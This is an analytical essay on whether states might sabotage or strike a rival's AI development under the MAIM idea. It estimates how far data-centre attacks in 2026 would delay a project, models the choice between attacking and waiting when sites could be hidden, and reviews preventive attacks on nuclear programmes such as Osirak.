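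He compares a severe crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may therefore win even if the other has a stronger army. A country defending its independence would usually care more than a country trying to take it away. AGI could make the leading country much richer and its army more effective without making it safe to invade China or Russia.

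To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived. Fearon considers both very unlikely. A first strike would have to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the defender could add decoys. A perfect missile defence would be harder still, because an opponent could overwhelm it or deliver weapons another way.

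If he is right, nuclear weapons reduce the follower's motive to attack, because they make it more dangerous to attack the leader and safer to do nothing.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of superiority. A "strategic monopoly" would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, perhaps by revealing the position of every submarine. "Subnuclear dominance" would leave the deterrent intact but give the leader sweeping advantages in other kinds of conflict, such as cyberattacks on a country's infrastructure. Fearon's argument works better against the idea of a strategic monopoly, because he accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that its opponent did not consider vital, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A state that is behind in AI might well consider that threat serious enough for sabotage, though probably not for nuclear war.

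The follower's leaders would also have to share his confidence. Mueller stresses that deterrence depends more on what they believe about AI than on what it can do. Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces. Fearon advises making those forces harder to destroy, which he thinks even a state without AGI could do. He concedes that the resulting arms race could create its own dangers.

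That remedy takes time. OpenAI describes a scenario in which military science advances by a century every decade. When the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected by the time the submarine retired. Submarines deter an attack because they are hard to find, so their owner would need to know whether they could stay hidden. A follower might doubt that it could repair its deterrent as fast as the leader's AI weakened it, which would again give it a reason to attack early.

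## How much delay could an attack cause?

An attack on a country's data centres would probably delay its AI development by a few months to a few years. The attack would be unlikely to end that development, because most of what a developer needs to start again is not in the data centres.

### What an attack leaves behind

A model's weights are files that a developer can store in several places. During training, the software saves the unfinished model at intervals, so a run that stops at one site can continue elsewhere from the last copy. The researchers usually survive an attack, along with their methods and data. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer can move training to another facility while it rebuilds the first.

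An attack succeeds to the extent that it delays the point at which the project reaches a given capability. Repair time is a poor guide to this delay, because a site might be out of action for a year while its most important work resumes elsewhere within days.

### Data centres damaged in 2026

Several owners have confirmed that military action damaged their data centres in 2026. The best-documented case is Iran's drone attack in March on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed near a third site, in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026).

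| Owner and place | Date in 2026 | Confirmed damage | What happened to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, UAE | March | Two sites hit directly | One of three zones could not be restored by September |
| AWS, Bahrain | March and April | Two zones disrupted | Whole region unavailable since April |
| MiroHost, Kyiv | September | Data centre destroyed | About one client in twenty affected |
| Datagroup, Ukraine | October | All equipment destroyed | Company says it cannot restore the site |
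| Yandex and Sberbank, Russia | October | Several sites hit | Faults in payments and other services |

AWS's forecasts got worse over time. In March it expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). At the end of April it said recovery would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). By September it had given up on recovering any data in Bahrain that customers had not already moved, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

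Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (2026) describes an internal AWS document, obtained by Business Insider, that listed only 19 racks as affected in a building that took a direct hit. That is too few to explain the wait, but engineers also had to repair the structure, dry it out and replace electrical and cooling equipment while the fighting continued.

Customers that could move their systems elsewhere did much better. Careem, a Middle Eastern ride-hailing company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia before Russia destroyed its data centre. A ballistic missile permanently destroyed the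 site of Datagroup, a telecommunications company, according to NV's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

Evidence from the war in Ukraine is less reliable because much of it comes from the two sides. *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026), from the Ukrainian site LB.ua, reports that six of the twelve large data centres belonging to Yandex, VK and Sberbank, three of Russia's biggest technology operators, were hit in October. Yandex and Sberbank acknowledged some of the hits. According to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026), the maker of the Ukrainian drones claimed to have disabled several modules at Yandex's largest site, which has a design capacity of 63 megawatts. Experts cited in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) think repairs in Russia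 could take months or years.

Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) adds up a month of Russian Defence Ministry announcements. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reports another claimed strike, on 2 December, but gives no information about the damage. We can't tell from claims like these how much computing anyone lost.

Most of the damaged sites ran ordinary cloud services, and even the largest Yandex site has only about a fifteenth of the power capacity of Colossus 2. The attacks are good evidence that a damaged site can stay closed for more than half a year, but weaker evidence of how far a well-funded AI developer would fall behind.

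### Losing half the chips

Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents, its stock doubles every year, and an attack destroys half of it. The country is left with what it had a year earlier, and if its stock keeps doubling every year, it stays a year behind its original path. By the same reasoning, losing 75% would set it back two years, and losing 90% would set it back three years and four months.

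That calculation assumes that the attack also halves every future delivery of chips. If the factories kept to their original schedule, the country would still receive a million new H100-equivalents in the first year, and the loss would matter less over time.

| Time after the attack | Planned stock (millions) | Actual stock (millions) | How far behind the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1 | 0.5 | 12 months |
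| 1 year | 2 | 1.5 | 5 months |
| 2 years | 4 | 3.5 | 2 months |
| 3 years | 8 | 7.5 | 1 month |

The new chips would still need buildings and power. If the attack had also destroyed the halls meant for them, the country would be further behind than the table shows.

The most important project could lose less than the country as a whole. If it used 300,000 H100-equivalents before the attack, and the rest ran commercial services and less urgent research, it could be restored to full size from the 500,000 that survived, leaving fewer for everyone else. If it used 600,000, it could get back at most 500,000, a loss of about three months of growth. Moving the work would also take some time, and chips spread across several sites are less useful for training than chips in one well-connected site.

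Better methods would also make up for lost chips. If the compute needed for a capability fell by a factor of three to ten a year, a project with half its chips and no replacements could reach that capability only four to eight months late. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the project would have fewer chips for the experiments that improve its methods.

Russia has already taken a step towards this kind of reallocation. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin ordered private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity and hand it over within 24 hours if the government asks. There may be little to spare, because industry sources estimate that customers already use nearly 90% of Russia's cloud capacity. Some companies are looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

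### A model of strikes on the United States and China

A quantitative model published in 2026 replaces these round numbers with forecasts of how much later the United States or China would reach superintelligence if an enemy destroyed part of its AI compute. The modeller chose a level of effective compute that might be enough for superintelligence, then forecast each country's stock of chips and its algorithmic progress, which speeds up as research compute grows. Removing some of the chips gives a second, slower timeline, and the delay is the difference between the two.

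A single attack on existing chips causes little delay in this model, even if it destroys 90% of them, because each year's deliveries are larger than the last. The delay is longer if the attack also reduces the supply of new chips, and longer still if the attacker keeps destroying 90% of new capacity as it comes into use. Overall, the modeller estimates a delay of one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is no more than three years in any scenario.

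Cutting off a rival's supply of chips is most effective years in advance. By the time there is strong evidence that the rival's project is dangerous, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs.

The model also covers a case in which a government takes over 90% of the surviving compute, gives it to the leading company and has the company use all of it for research. This nearly cancels out the effect of a one-off attack on both existing chips and new supply. After a smaller attack, the leading company could have more research compute than it would have had in peacetime.

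The results differ by country mainly because the countries start from different positions. In the model, China's share of the world's AI compute falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of the attack as the United States restricts its imports. An American attack would therefore have fewer targets, though the modeller still considers it enormously difficult against a nuclear power. A Chinese attack looks almost infeasible because China would have to destroy much more computing capacity with forces less able to reach it. Damaging the chip supply would also hurt China, which depends on imported and smuggled chips. China would therefore have more reason to fear falling behind but less ability to prevent it by force.

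Several assumptions lower the estimates of delay. One is that the defender keeps building at the planned pace, although the modeller concedes that investors and insurers might refuse to back buildings that an enemy could destroy. Evidence from the Gulf is mixed. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found that construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects had generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. But Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease at a planned 5-gigawatt campus in the UAE more than a year after announcing its involvement.

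The model also assumes that AI research speeds itself up and that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If progress depends more on large experiments, losing chips would cause a longer delay. Data on China's computing capacity is sparse. The model also covers only the destruction of compute, so it gives no estimate for cyberattacks or the loss of key staff. I trust its general finding, that replacement and reallocation offset much of the loss, more than its estimates of the delay in years.

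### Cyberattacks, shortages and physical attacks

A state that wants to delay a rival has to weigh the time it might gain against the chance of being identified and the risk of a wider war. The estimates of delay from cyber sabotage in this comparison are rough judgements based on how training works, since there is little public evidence to test them against.

| Method | Likely delay to the project | Can the victim identify the attacker? | Risk of escalation |
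|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber sabotage | Days to months | Often difficult | Lower if the damage is limited |
| Loss of power or supplies | Roughly as long as the shortage lasts | Easy for an embargo or blockade, harder for covert sabotage | Ranges from low for trade limits to very high for a blockade |
| Physical attack | Weeks to years, depending on scale and spare capacity | Usually easy | Highest |

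If engineers notice that someone has tampered with a training run, they can restore an earlier saved copy of the model and lose only the work since then. A fault they don't notice could waste the whole run. American developers are probably vulnerable to such tampering now. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns of major gaps in their cyber and physical security, and of Chinese components that could carry hidden flaws into data centres. But a cyberattack is hard to repeat, because the victim repairs the weakness, checks its staff more carefully and may disconnect its most sensitive systems from outside networks.

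Identifying the attacker could also become harder. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style and communication habits, so the victim might retaliate against the wrong state.

Shortages do the most harm when data centres are also physically damaged. A shortage of chips alone would slow the growth of existing data centres but leave them running. LB.ua expects sanctions to prolong repairs in Russia, because companies have to buy advanced chips through third countries at several times the price. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz has also delayed some construction in the Gulf.

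A follower might prefer theft to any of these, although theft would not delay the leader. The commenter who wrote as a co-author of the MAIM paper argues that stealing a rival's model weights is also a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

### When the strongest project is somewhere else

All these estimates assume that the attacker knows which sites matter. If a state's most advanced research runs on 100,000 H100-equivalents at a hidden site, an enemy could destroy half a million elsewhere without immediately interrupting that research. The hidden project might slow down later if it relied on open sites for new models or on the same suppliers for chips, but it might also benefit if the government sent it the best surviving equipment and staff in response.

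Satellite images could show the attacker that a known building had burned, but not whether the research had stopped or moved elsewhere. Other governments might see the damage and assume a delay of years when the real delay was only months.

An attack would also encourage the victim to make its remaining sites harder to find and destroy. The UAE, which has far fewer resources than the United States or China, is already considering spreading its planned AI campus across the country and putting some facilities underground. The model's longest delays require the attacker to keep destroying new capacity for as long as the victim keeps building it, which is impossible at sites the attacker can't find.

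## How does the possibility of hidden sites change the incentive to attack?

The incentive to attack is probably strongest while a government can still find a rival's training site but expects to lose track of it soon. If it expects the site to stay visible, the government can wait for better evidence that the project is dangerous. Once the site has disappeared, an attack will probably miss it. Leaders who expect to lose track of the site soon may believe they have to attack now or lose the chance, even though they know little about the project.

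### What hiding does to an attacker's calculation

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists concealment, hardened buildings and spare capacity as ways to discourage an attack by making it look unlikely to succeed. These measures work even if the attacker doubts every threat of retaliation. But Mueller warns that an attacker can strike whichever weak points remain, so a state that hides one site and leaves the rest of its AI industry exposed may gain little.

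The same protection gives a rival a reason to attack before it is in place. It also makes innocence harder to prove. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a secret project, and searches for it. If such a search finds a real project nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the estimate to about 2%. If it finds one only one time in five, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to 17%. In the second case, a state that had kept its promise not to build a secret site would get almost no credit, and would have less reason to keep the promise.

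### A model of attacking or waiting

An invented model shows how these effects combine. An observer is watching a builder's AI project and can attack now or wait. It considers five things:

- p is the chance that the project succeeds if nobody interferes.
- L is the observer's loss if it succeeds.
- W is the cost of an attack, including the risk of retaliation. The observer pays it whether or not the attack works.
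- d₀ and d₁ are the chances of finding the site now and later.
- k is the chance that an attack stops a project once the attacker has found it.

If the observer waits, it learns whether the project is going to succeed and still has time for one attack. Its expected results are:

Attack now = −W − pL(1 − kd₀)

Wait = p × (the better of −L and −W − L(1 − kd₁))

A later attack pays only if kd₁L is greater than W. When it does, attacking now beats waiting if

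pkL(d₀ − d₁) > (1 − p)W

The left side is the protection the observer loses because the site becomes harder to find. The right side is what it saves by not attacking projects that would have failed anyway. If a later attack would not be worthwhile, the observer compares attacking now with never attacking, and attacks now if pkLd₀ exceeds W.

The table uses p = 0.3, L = 100, W = 20 and k = 0.8. None of these values is a real-world estimate.

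| Site | Chance of finding it now | Chance of finding it later | Result of attacking now | Result of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always visible | 0.9 | 0.9 | −28.4 | −14.4 | Wait, then attack only if the project is going to succeed |
| About to disappear | 0.9 | 0.2 | −28.4 | −30 | Attack now |
| Already hidden | 0.2 | 0.2 | −45.2 | −30 | Never attack |

An attack on the visible site has a 72% chance of stopping the project. Attacking now causes a loss of 20 from the attack itself and an expected loss of 8.4 from the chance that the project survives, or 28.4 in total. Waiting is much better if the site will stay visible, because there is a 70% chance that no attack will be needed. If the site is about to disappear, a later attack would have only a 16% chance of working. It would prevent an average loss of 16 but cause a loss of 20, so an observer that waits faces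 the full expected loss of 30.

In this model, attacking now can be better than waiting only if the observer expects the site to become harder to find. Otherwise, the observer could make the same attack later with more information.

The builder faces a 30% chance of attack if its site stays visible, and none if it can hide the site before anyone notices. But if the observer notices the move in time, an attack is certain, even though the project would probably have failed. The builder therefore has a reason to hide quickly and without warning, and the observer has a reason to react to the first sign of a move.

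Algorithmic progress could create the same pressure even if no one builds a secret site. As the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, a rival can foresee that a project now too large to hide will soon fit into a site that is much harder to spot.

### How narrow the result is

In the middle row, attacking now is better by only 1.6 points. A small change in almost any of the numbers reverses the choice.

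| Quantity | Value in the example | The observer no longer attacks now if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project succeeds | 0.3 | below 0.28 |
| Loss if it succeeds | 100 | below 93 |
| Cost of an attack | 20 | above 21.6 |
| Chance of stopping a site once found | 0.8 | below 0.74 |
| Chance of finding it now | 0.9 | below 0.83 |
| Chance of finding it later | 0.2 | above 0.32 |

The 80% chance of stopping the project is probably too high, since attacks on data centres mostly cause delay. If an attack removed only 40% of the expected loss, attacking now would prevent an expected loss of 10.8 but cause a loss of 20, so the observer would not attack even a disappearing site.

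An attack becomes much more attractive if L is 300 instead of 100, as it might be for leaders who expect permanent domination. Attacking the disappearing site then gives −45.2, and waiting gives −81.6. Once these leaders knew the project would succeed, they would also attack a site that was already hidden, because even a 16% chance of stopping the project would justify an attack.

A lower attack cost has a similar effect. With L back at 100 and an attack cost of 5, which might be the case for covert sabotage, the observer attacks now if its chance of finding the site will fall from 0.9 to 0.75. At a cost of 20, the chance has to fall almost to 0.3. Fear of losing sight of a project therefore explains early sabotage much better than it explains a missile strike on a nuclear power.

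The model also assumes that the project can't finish while the observer waits. Without that assumption, the observer of an always visible site should still wait unless there is at least a 90% chance that a successful project would finish before the observer could respond. A fast project and a disappearing site are more dangerous together than either is alone, because the threshold drops to 73% if the chance of finding the site is going to fall to 50%.

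Waiting is also less useful if the observer would learn little in the meantime. If it would learn nothing, waiting would not help it avoid making needless attacks. Even a slight expected fall in visibility would then favour attacking now, provided that attacking was better than never attacking.

### Attacks on projects that do not exist

The chance that a project succeeds, p, depends on both whether a secret project exists and whether it would work, and the observer may be unsure of either. Suppose the observer starts with a 5% suspicion that its rival has a secret project. It then receives a report that it would get 80% of the time if the project were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The report raises its suspicion to 30%. If the observer assumes that any real project would succeed and that the site is about to disappear, attacking is its better option under the example's numbers,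 even though seven out of ten such attacks would hit a country with no secret project.

When attacks have a lower cost, the share that are mistaken can be even higher, because less evidence is needed to justify an attack. At a cost of 5, an 8% suspicion would be enough, and more than nine in ten attacks made at that level of suspicion would be mistaken.

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. Their model also helps explain why a powerful state might attack a weaker one on ambiguous evidence. War between two nuclear powers would be so destructive that leaders should demand much stronger evidence, at least before attacking openly.

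Their model differs from the invented one because the weaker side first decides whether to invest in arms. If its rival can see that decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and there is no war. If the investment can stay secret, the weaker side is tempted to arm before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without proof of an investment. The possibility of hiding therefore does harm even before anyone has built a site, because the threat of attack no longer reliably prevents the project.

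This result may apply less well to AI. Debs and Monteiro distinguish power that comes from deliberate military investment from power that comes from economic growth. A government is much less likely to give up an AI industry with large commercial revenues than to decide against building a weapon. Perfect visibility would then not be enough to prevent the shift in power. It would mainly help the observer tell ordinary growth from a bid for superintelligence, if the two look different.

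### When silence raises suspicion

In practice, an observer that waited would get scattered clues rather than a clear answer. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that has imperfect information about another state's nuclear programme. Without a deal, it waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. It can wait too long and find that the other state already has the bomb, or attack a programme less advanced than it feared.

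The programme has two stages. In each period, it may complete the first stage with probability ε, and once it is in the second stage, it may produce a weapon with probability λ. The observer sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached, and attacks at once if it has reached the second. Most interesting is what happens when the observer hears nothing. The mathematical appendix by Bas and Coe gives the observer's estimate, after n silent periods, that the programme is in its second stage:

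Estimate = S / (1 + S), where S = ε(α + α² + … + αⁿ) and α = (1 − λ) / (1 − ε)

If the programme has a 20% chance each month of completing the first stage and then a 10% chance each month of completing the second, the observer's estimate of the probability that the first stage is complete is 18% after one silent month, 59% after five and 80% after ten. The observer can therefore eventually attack without any new evidence. The observer assumes that the programme has kept going because, in this model, the builder always invests when it can.

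If the second stage is quicker than the first, the suspicion levels off. If the two monthly chances are reversed, it never exceeds 44%. This is because Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns immediately when a state gets the bomb. When the second stage is quick and no bomb has appeared, the programme is probably still in its first stage.

AI might not offer that reassurance. A state could keep a finished model secret and use it only for research, so an observer could infer little from the absence of a public success. The observer would increasingly suspect that the project was finished or nearly finished. On the other hand, a nuclear programme becomes much more dangerous when it produces its first weapon, whereas AI capabilities improve by degrees. An observer might wait a long time for a second stage that it could never clearly recognise.

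Bas and Coe also conclude that slowing a nuclear programme, or watching it more closely, may encourage a state to pursue one. This may be because an observer that trusts its intelligence can let a programme continue for longer. In the "always visible" row of the invented model, for example, the observer tolerates the project until it becomes threatening. Better detection might therefore reduce attacks without reducing the number of AI projects.

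In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Bas and Coe find that when one side already has a new military technology, war is more likely if the other side's acquisition of it would cause a large, likely and lasting shift in power. When neither side has it, war is more likely if one is more likely than the other to get it. A secret site could create that imbalance, or make leaders wrongly believe it exists. It would also worry a state more if that state already had AGI and wanted to keep its monopoly. Burdette and Demelash consider war relatively more likely in that situation.

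Uncertainty can also discourage war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* criticises the usual assumption that states know in advance how power will shift. In its model, states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. This fits the idea that states gain by waiting and learning. The result is less reassuring when a rival's present capabilities are also hidden, because states then have little evidence on which to base their estimates.

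The prospect of a site disappearing from view may also make a deal possible. In the invented model, a reliable promise to keep the site visible would improve the observer's position from −28.4 to −14.4. In a separate theory of nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that states can reach a deal only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one may refuse an early deal and continue its programme.

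### What game models of the AI race leave out

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first country to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a less than even chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss c from accidents, misuse or conflict.

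If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If it is less than c, each country does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

This model has no option to attack, and both countries have the same information about the rewards and risks. A small extension shows why secret acceleration would matter anyway. Let h be a country's estimate of the chance that its rival is secretly accelerating. It should accelerate too if

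(0.5 − x)(A − B) > (1 − h)c

With the invented values A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 20, the left side is 16. If both countries could see each other clearly, restraint would be stable because 16 is less than 20. But a country would abandon restraint once it thought the chance that its rival was cheating was above 20%. If c were 40, it would hold back until that chance reached 60%. Some countries might respond to the same suspicion by building faster rather than attacking.

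Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them gets AGI. Restraint can last if the countries expect many rounds, gain enough from it in the meantime, and punish a cheater by accelerating permanently. But they point out that a country can only punish cheating it detects.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single game in which cooperation gives the United States and China the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, which make the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds growing dangers that threaten both countries, such as misaligned AI.

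Root is more pessimistic about repeated play than Abraham and colleagues. The comparison suggests that repetition helps only when the countries have something to lose in later rounds, but a successful first strike or a decisive AI breakthrough could prevent any later rounds.

These models identify what would make an attack more tempting, given assumptions about what leaders know and want. None gives the probability of an attack. Leaders who misjudge a rival's progress, or who refuse to start a war, could behave quite differently.

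### The dispute over observability

MAIM works only if states can detect a rival's attempt to build superintelligence in time to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that neither the United States nor China can count on this. The United States might see China collecting advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a superintelligence project, which could start an unnecessary conflict. It might also miss a new model design that brought superintelligence close, which could leave it facing an unmatched rival.

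Arnold first objects that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much, and none of them is visible in satellite images. He points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials and many AI developers in January 2025. R1 needed less infrastructure than leading American models. The surprise is good evidence that outsiders can misjudge a rival's methods, but weaker evidence of how long a state could hide a major success, because DeepSeek published its model.

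Speed makes the problem worse because a government with worrying but incomplete evidence has to choose between waiting for more and attacking before it is too late. Arnold fears that each side might conclude that the other is about to attack and decide to attack first. The invented model doesn't include this spiral because only one side in it can attack. If both could, each would have to worry about being attacked, which would make waiting riskier.

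He also expects development to spread across many companies and sites. The United States has at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models, which gives Chinese intelligence a lot to watch, but he considers their security lax. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate, although their published models reveal something about their progress. One country might therefore be much less likely than the other to find a secret project, and it would have more reason to fear that its rival was hiding one.

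Even successful spying could raise tensions. An agent who can find out how close a rival is to superintelligence may also be able to steal its methods, so the rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft. Governments might also spread false information to make their projects look less advanced. If this worked, it could prevent an attack, but a rival that discovered the deception would trust later reassurances even less.

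Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They propose inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and they include scientists' professional activities among the things to monitor. They also suggest that AI could help with verification when development needs less computing power or becomes less centralised. Arnold replies that these tools do not yet exist and might arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

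The defenders have a stronger answer if a dangerous project takes a long time. If a rival has a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project, it has a 27% chance of finding one that lasts three months, 72% for one year, and 92% for two years. A hidden site with a tenth of an open project's chips would probably make research progress more slowly, which would give spies more time to find it. The builder would have to consider this cumulative risk even if the chance of discovery in any one month was low.

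A state would still have to discover a hidden site early enough, and with convincing enough evidence, to justify action. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A cyberattack might require less certainty, but it would also cause less delay.

Arnold's argument is more convincing for rapid or widely dispersed projects, while the defenders' is more convincing for large projects that run for a year or more. He does not reject MAIM altogether, but wants governments to track more kinds of evidence and agree on clearer thresholds for action. However, better evidence about declared data centres would do little to resolve suspicions about a site that nobody had found.

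### Hidden reserves and hidden missiles

Someone could object that hiding can sometimes be stabilising. Missiles hidden on submarines discourage a first strike, and their owner has no need to fire early for fear of losing them. A hidden reserve site might protect an AI project in the same way, because work could continue there if an attack destroyed the open sites.

In the invented model, a reserve reduces the incentive to attack a visible project. If the reserve has an 80% chance of keeping the project going, attacking the known site has only a 16% chance of stopping the project, down from 80%. Attacking a project that was going to succeed would then spare the observer an average loss of 14.4, which is less than the loss of 20 from the attack itself. A reserve with at least a 72% chance of working would remove the incentive to attack.

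The reserve gives that protection only once it is ready. An observer that learns the builder is preparing one faces the same choice as it does when a site is about to disappear, and attacking now is again better by 1.6 points. If the observer also believes the reserve will raise the project's chance of success from 30% to 40%, the advantage of attacking now grows to 8.8 points. A reserve that would be stabilising in the long run could therefore provoke an attack before it is finished.

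Hidden AI sites also differ from missiles on a submarine because a working site can improve its models every month while it is hidden. Rivals can't see whether the site is a backup or the main project, so they might treat even a genuine backup as a secret bid for superintelligence.

An AI reserve also works by limiting what an attacker can gain, not by threatening immediate punishment, so Mueller would class it as protection rather than retaliation. If Fearon is right that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable, the United States and China don't need secret AI sites to protect them from conquest, because their nuclear weapons already do.

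Some forms of resilience are less threatening. A state can keep copies of its models in several places, spread its open data centres among allies, and prepare to replace damaged equipment without adding secret computing power. Mueller thinks many such measures pose little or no threat to others, although they can be expensive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a more resilient AI industry as part of a strategy for avoiding disaster during the transition to AGI, rather than for winning the race or slowing it down.

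Any kind of resilience conflicts with the logic of MAIM, because a state whose project can survive sabotage has less reason to fear it. Mueller says a state can't maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. Visible spare capacity seems the better compromise, since it makes an attack less useful but still lets rivals see how much computing power the state has.

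## What did states do when they suspected hidden weapons programmes?

States that suspected a rival of secretly building weapons have usually decided against attacking. When they did attack, they often delayed the programme but then knew less about what was left of it. Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons, whose materials are easier to recognise than anything in an AI project, so it probably overstates how easy detection would be for AI.

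### Many plans, few attacks

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during wars already under way, such as the Iran–Iraq War. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer counts only three attacks aimed specifically at a nuclear programme. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

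Governments have often planned attacks that they didn't carry out. India considered destroying Pakistan's enrichment plant several times in the 1980s and once called off an approved raid at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked for American help to attack a South African plant in the 1970s, and the United States considered bombing North Korea in 1994 before the two countries reached a deal.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked or seriously considered attacking another's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to do so when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the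 same result for violent conflict, the only condition for which the record of the reproduction gives figures. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the cases were well chosen.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the risk of retaliation nor international condemnation discouraged states. Yet Fuhrmann writes in his own history that the United States left Chinese and North Korean facilities alone partly because the consequences of an attack looked too serious, and that India feared condemnation. The two accounts may be compatible because the data include plans as well as attacks. Leaders who feel threatened may ask for a plan despite the risks, then decide against carrying it out because of them.

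### Osirak, a reactor under inspection

Israel tried sabotage before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. In April 1979 its agents damaged the reactor cores at a plant in France, which was supplying them. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, before it started operating.

Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* argues that Iraq's Osiraq reactor was a poor route to a bomb. Estimates of how much plutonium it could produce ranged from the CIA's 1 kilogram a year to Israel's 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb would need about 5 kilograms. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited regularly. To divert enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times without anyone noticing. France could also have stopped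 supplying fuel.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein freed Iraq's leading nuclear physicist from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter says the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures call for some caution because much of what we know about the programme comes from former Iraqi scientists who disagree with one another. One of them is Khidhir Hamza, whose former co-author concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate his experiences.

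Scholars disagree about whether Iraq had a weapons programme before the attack on Osirak. Reiter, citing Hamza's memoir, says Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme "that did not previously exist". Based on interviews with Iraqi scientists, she called the earlier effort "both directionless and disorganized", according to USC Dornsife.

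She also found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route. Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid, thinks this is why Iraq had no bomb by 1991. Reiter replies that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that Iraqi scientists still hadn't solved problems with the weapon's design in 1991. He cites an estimate that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the raid, but the raid didn't end its interest in nuclear weapons.

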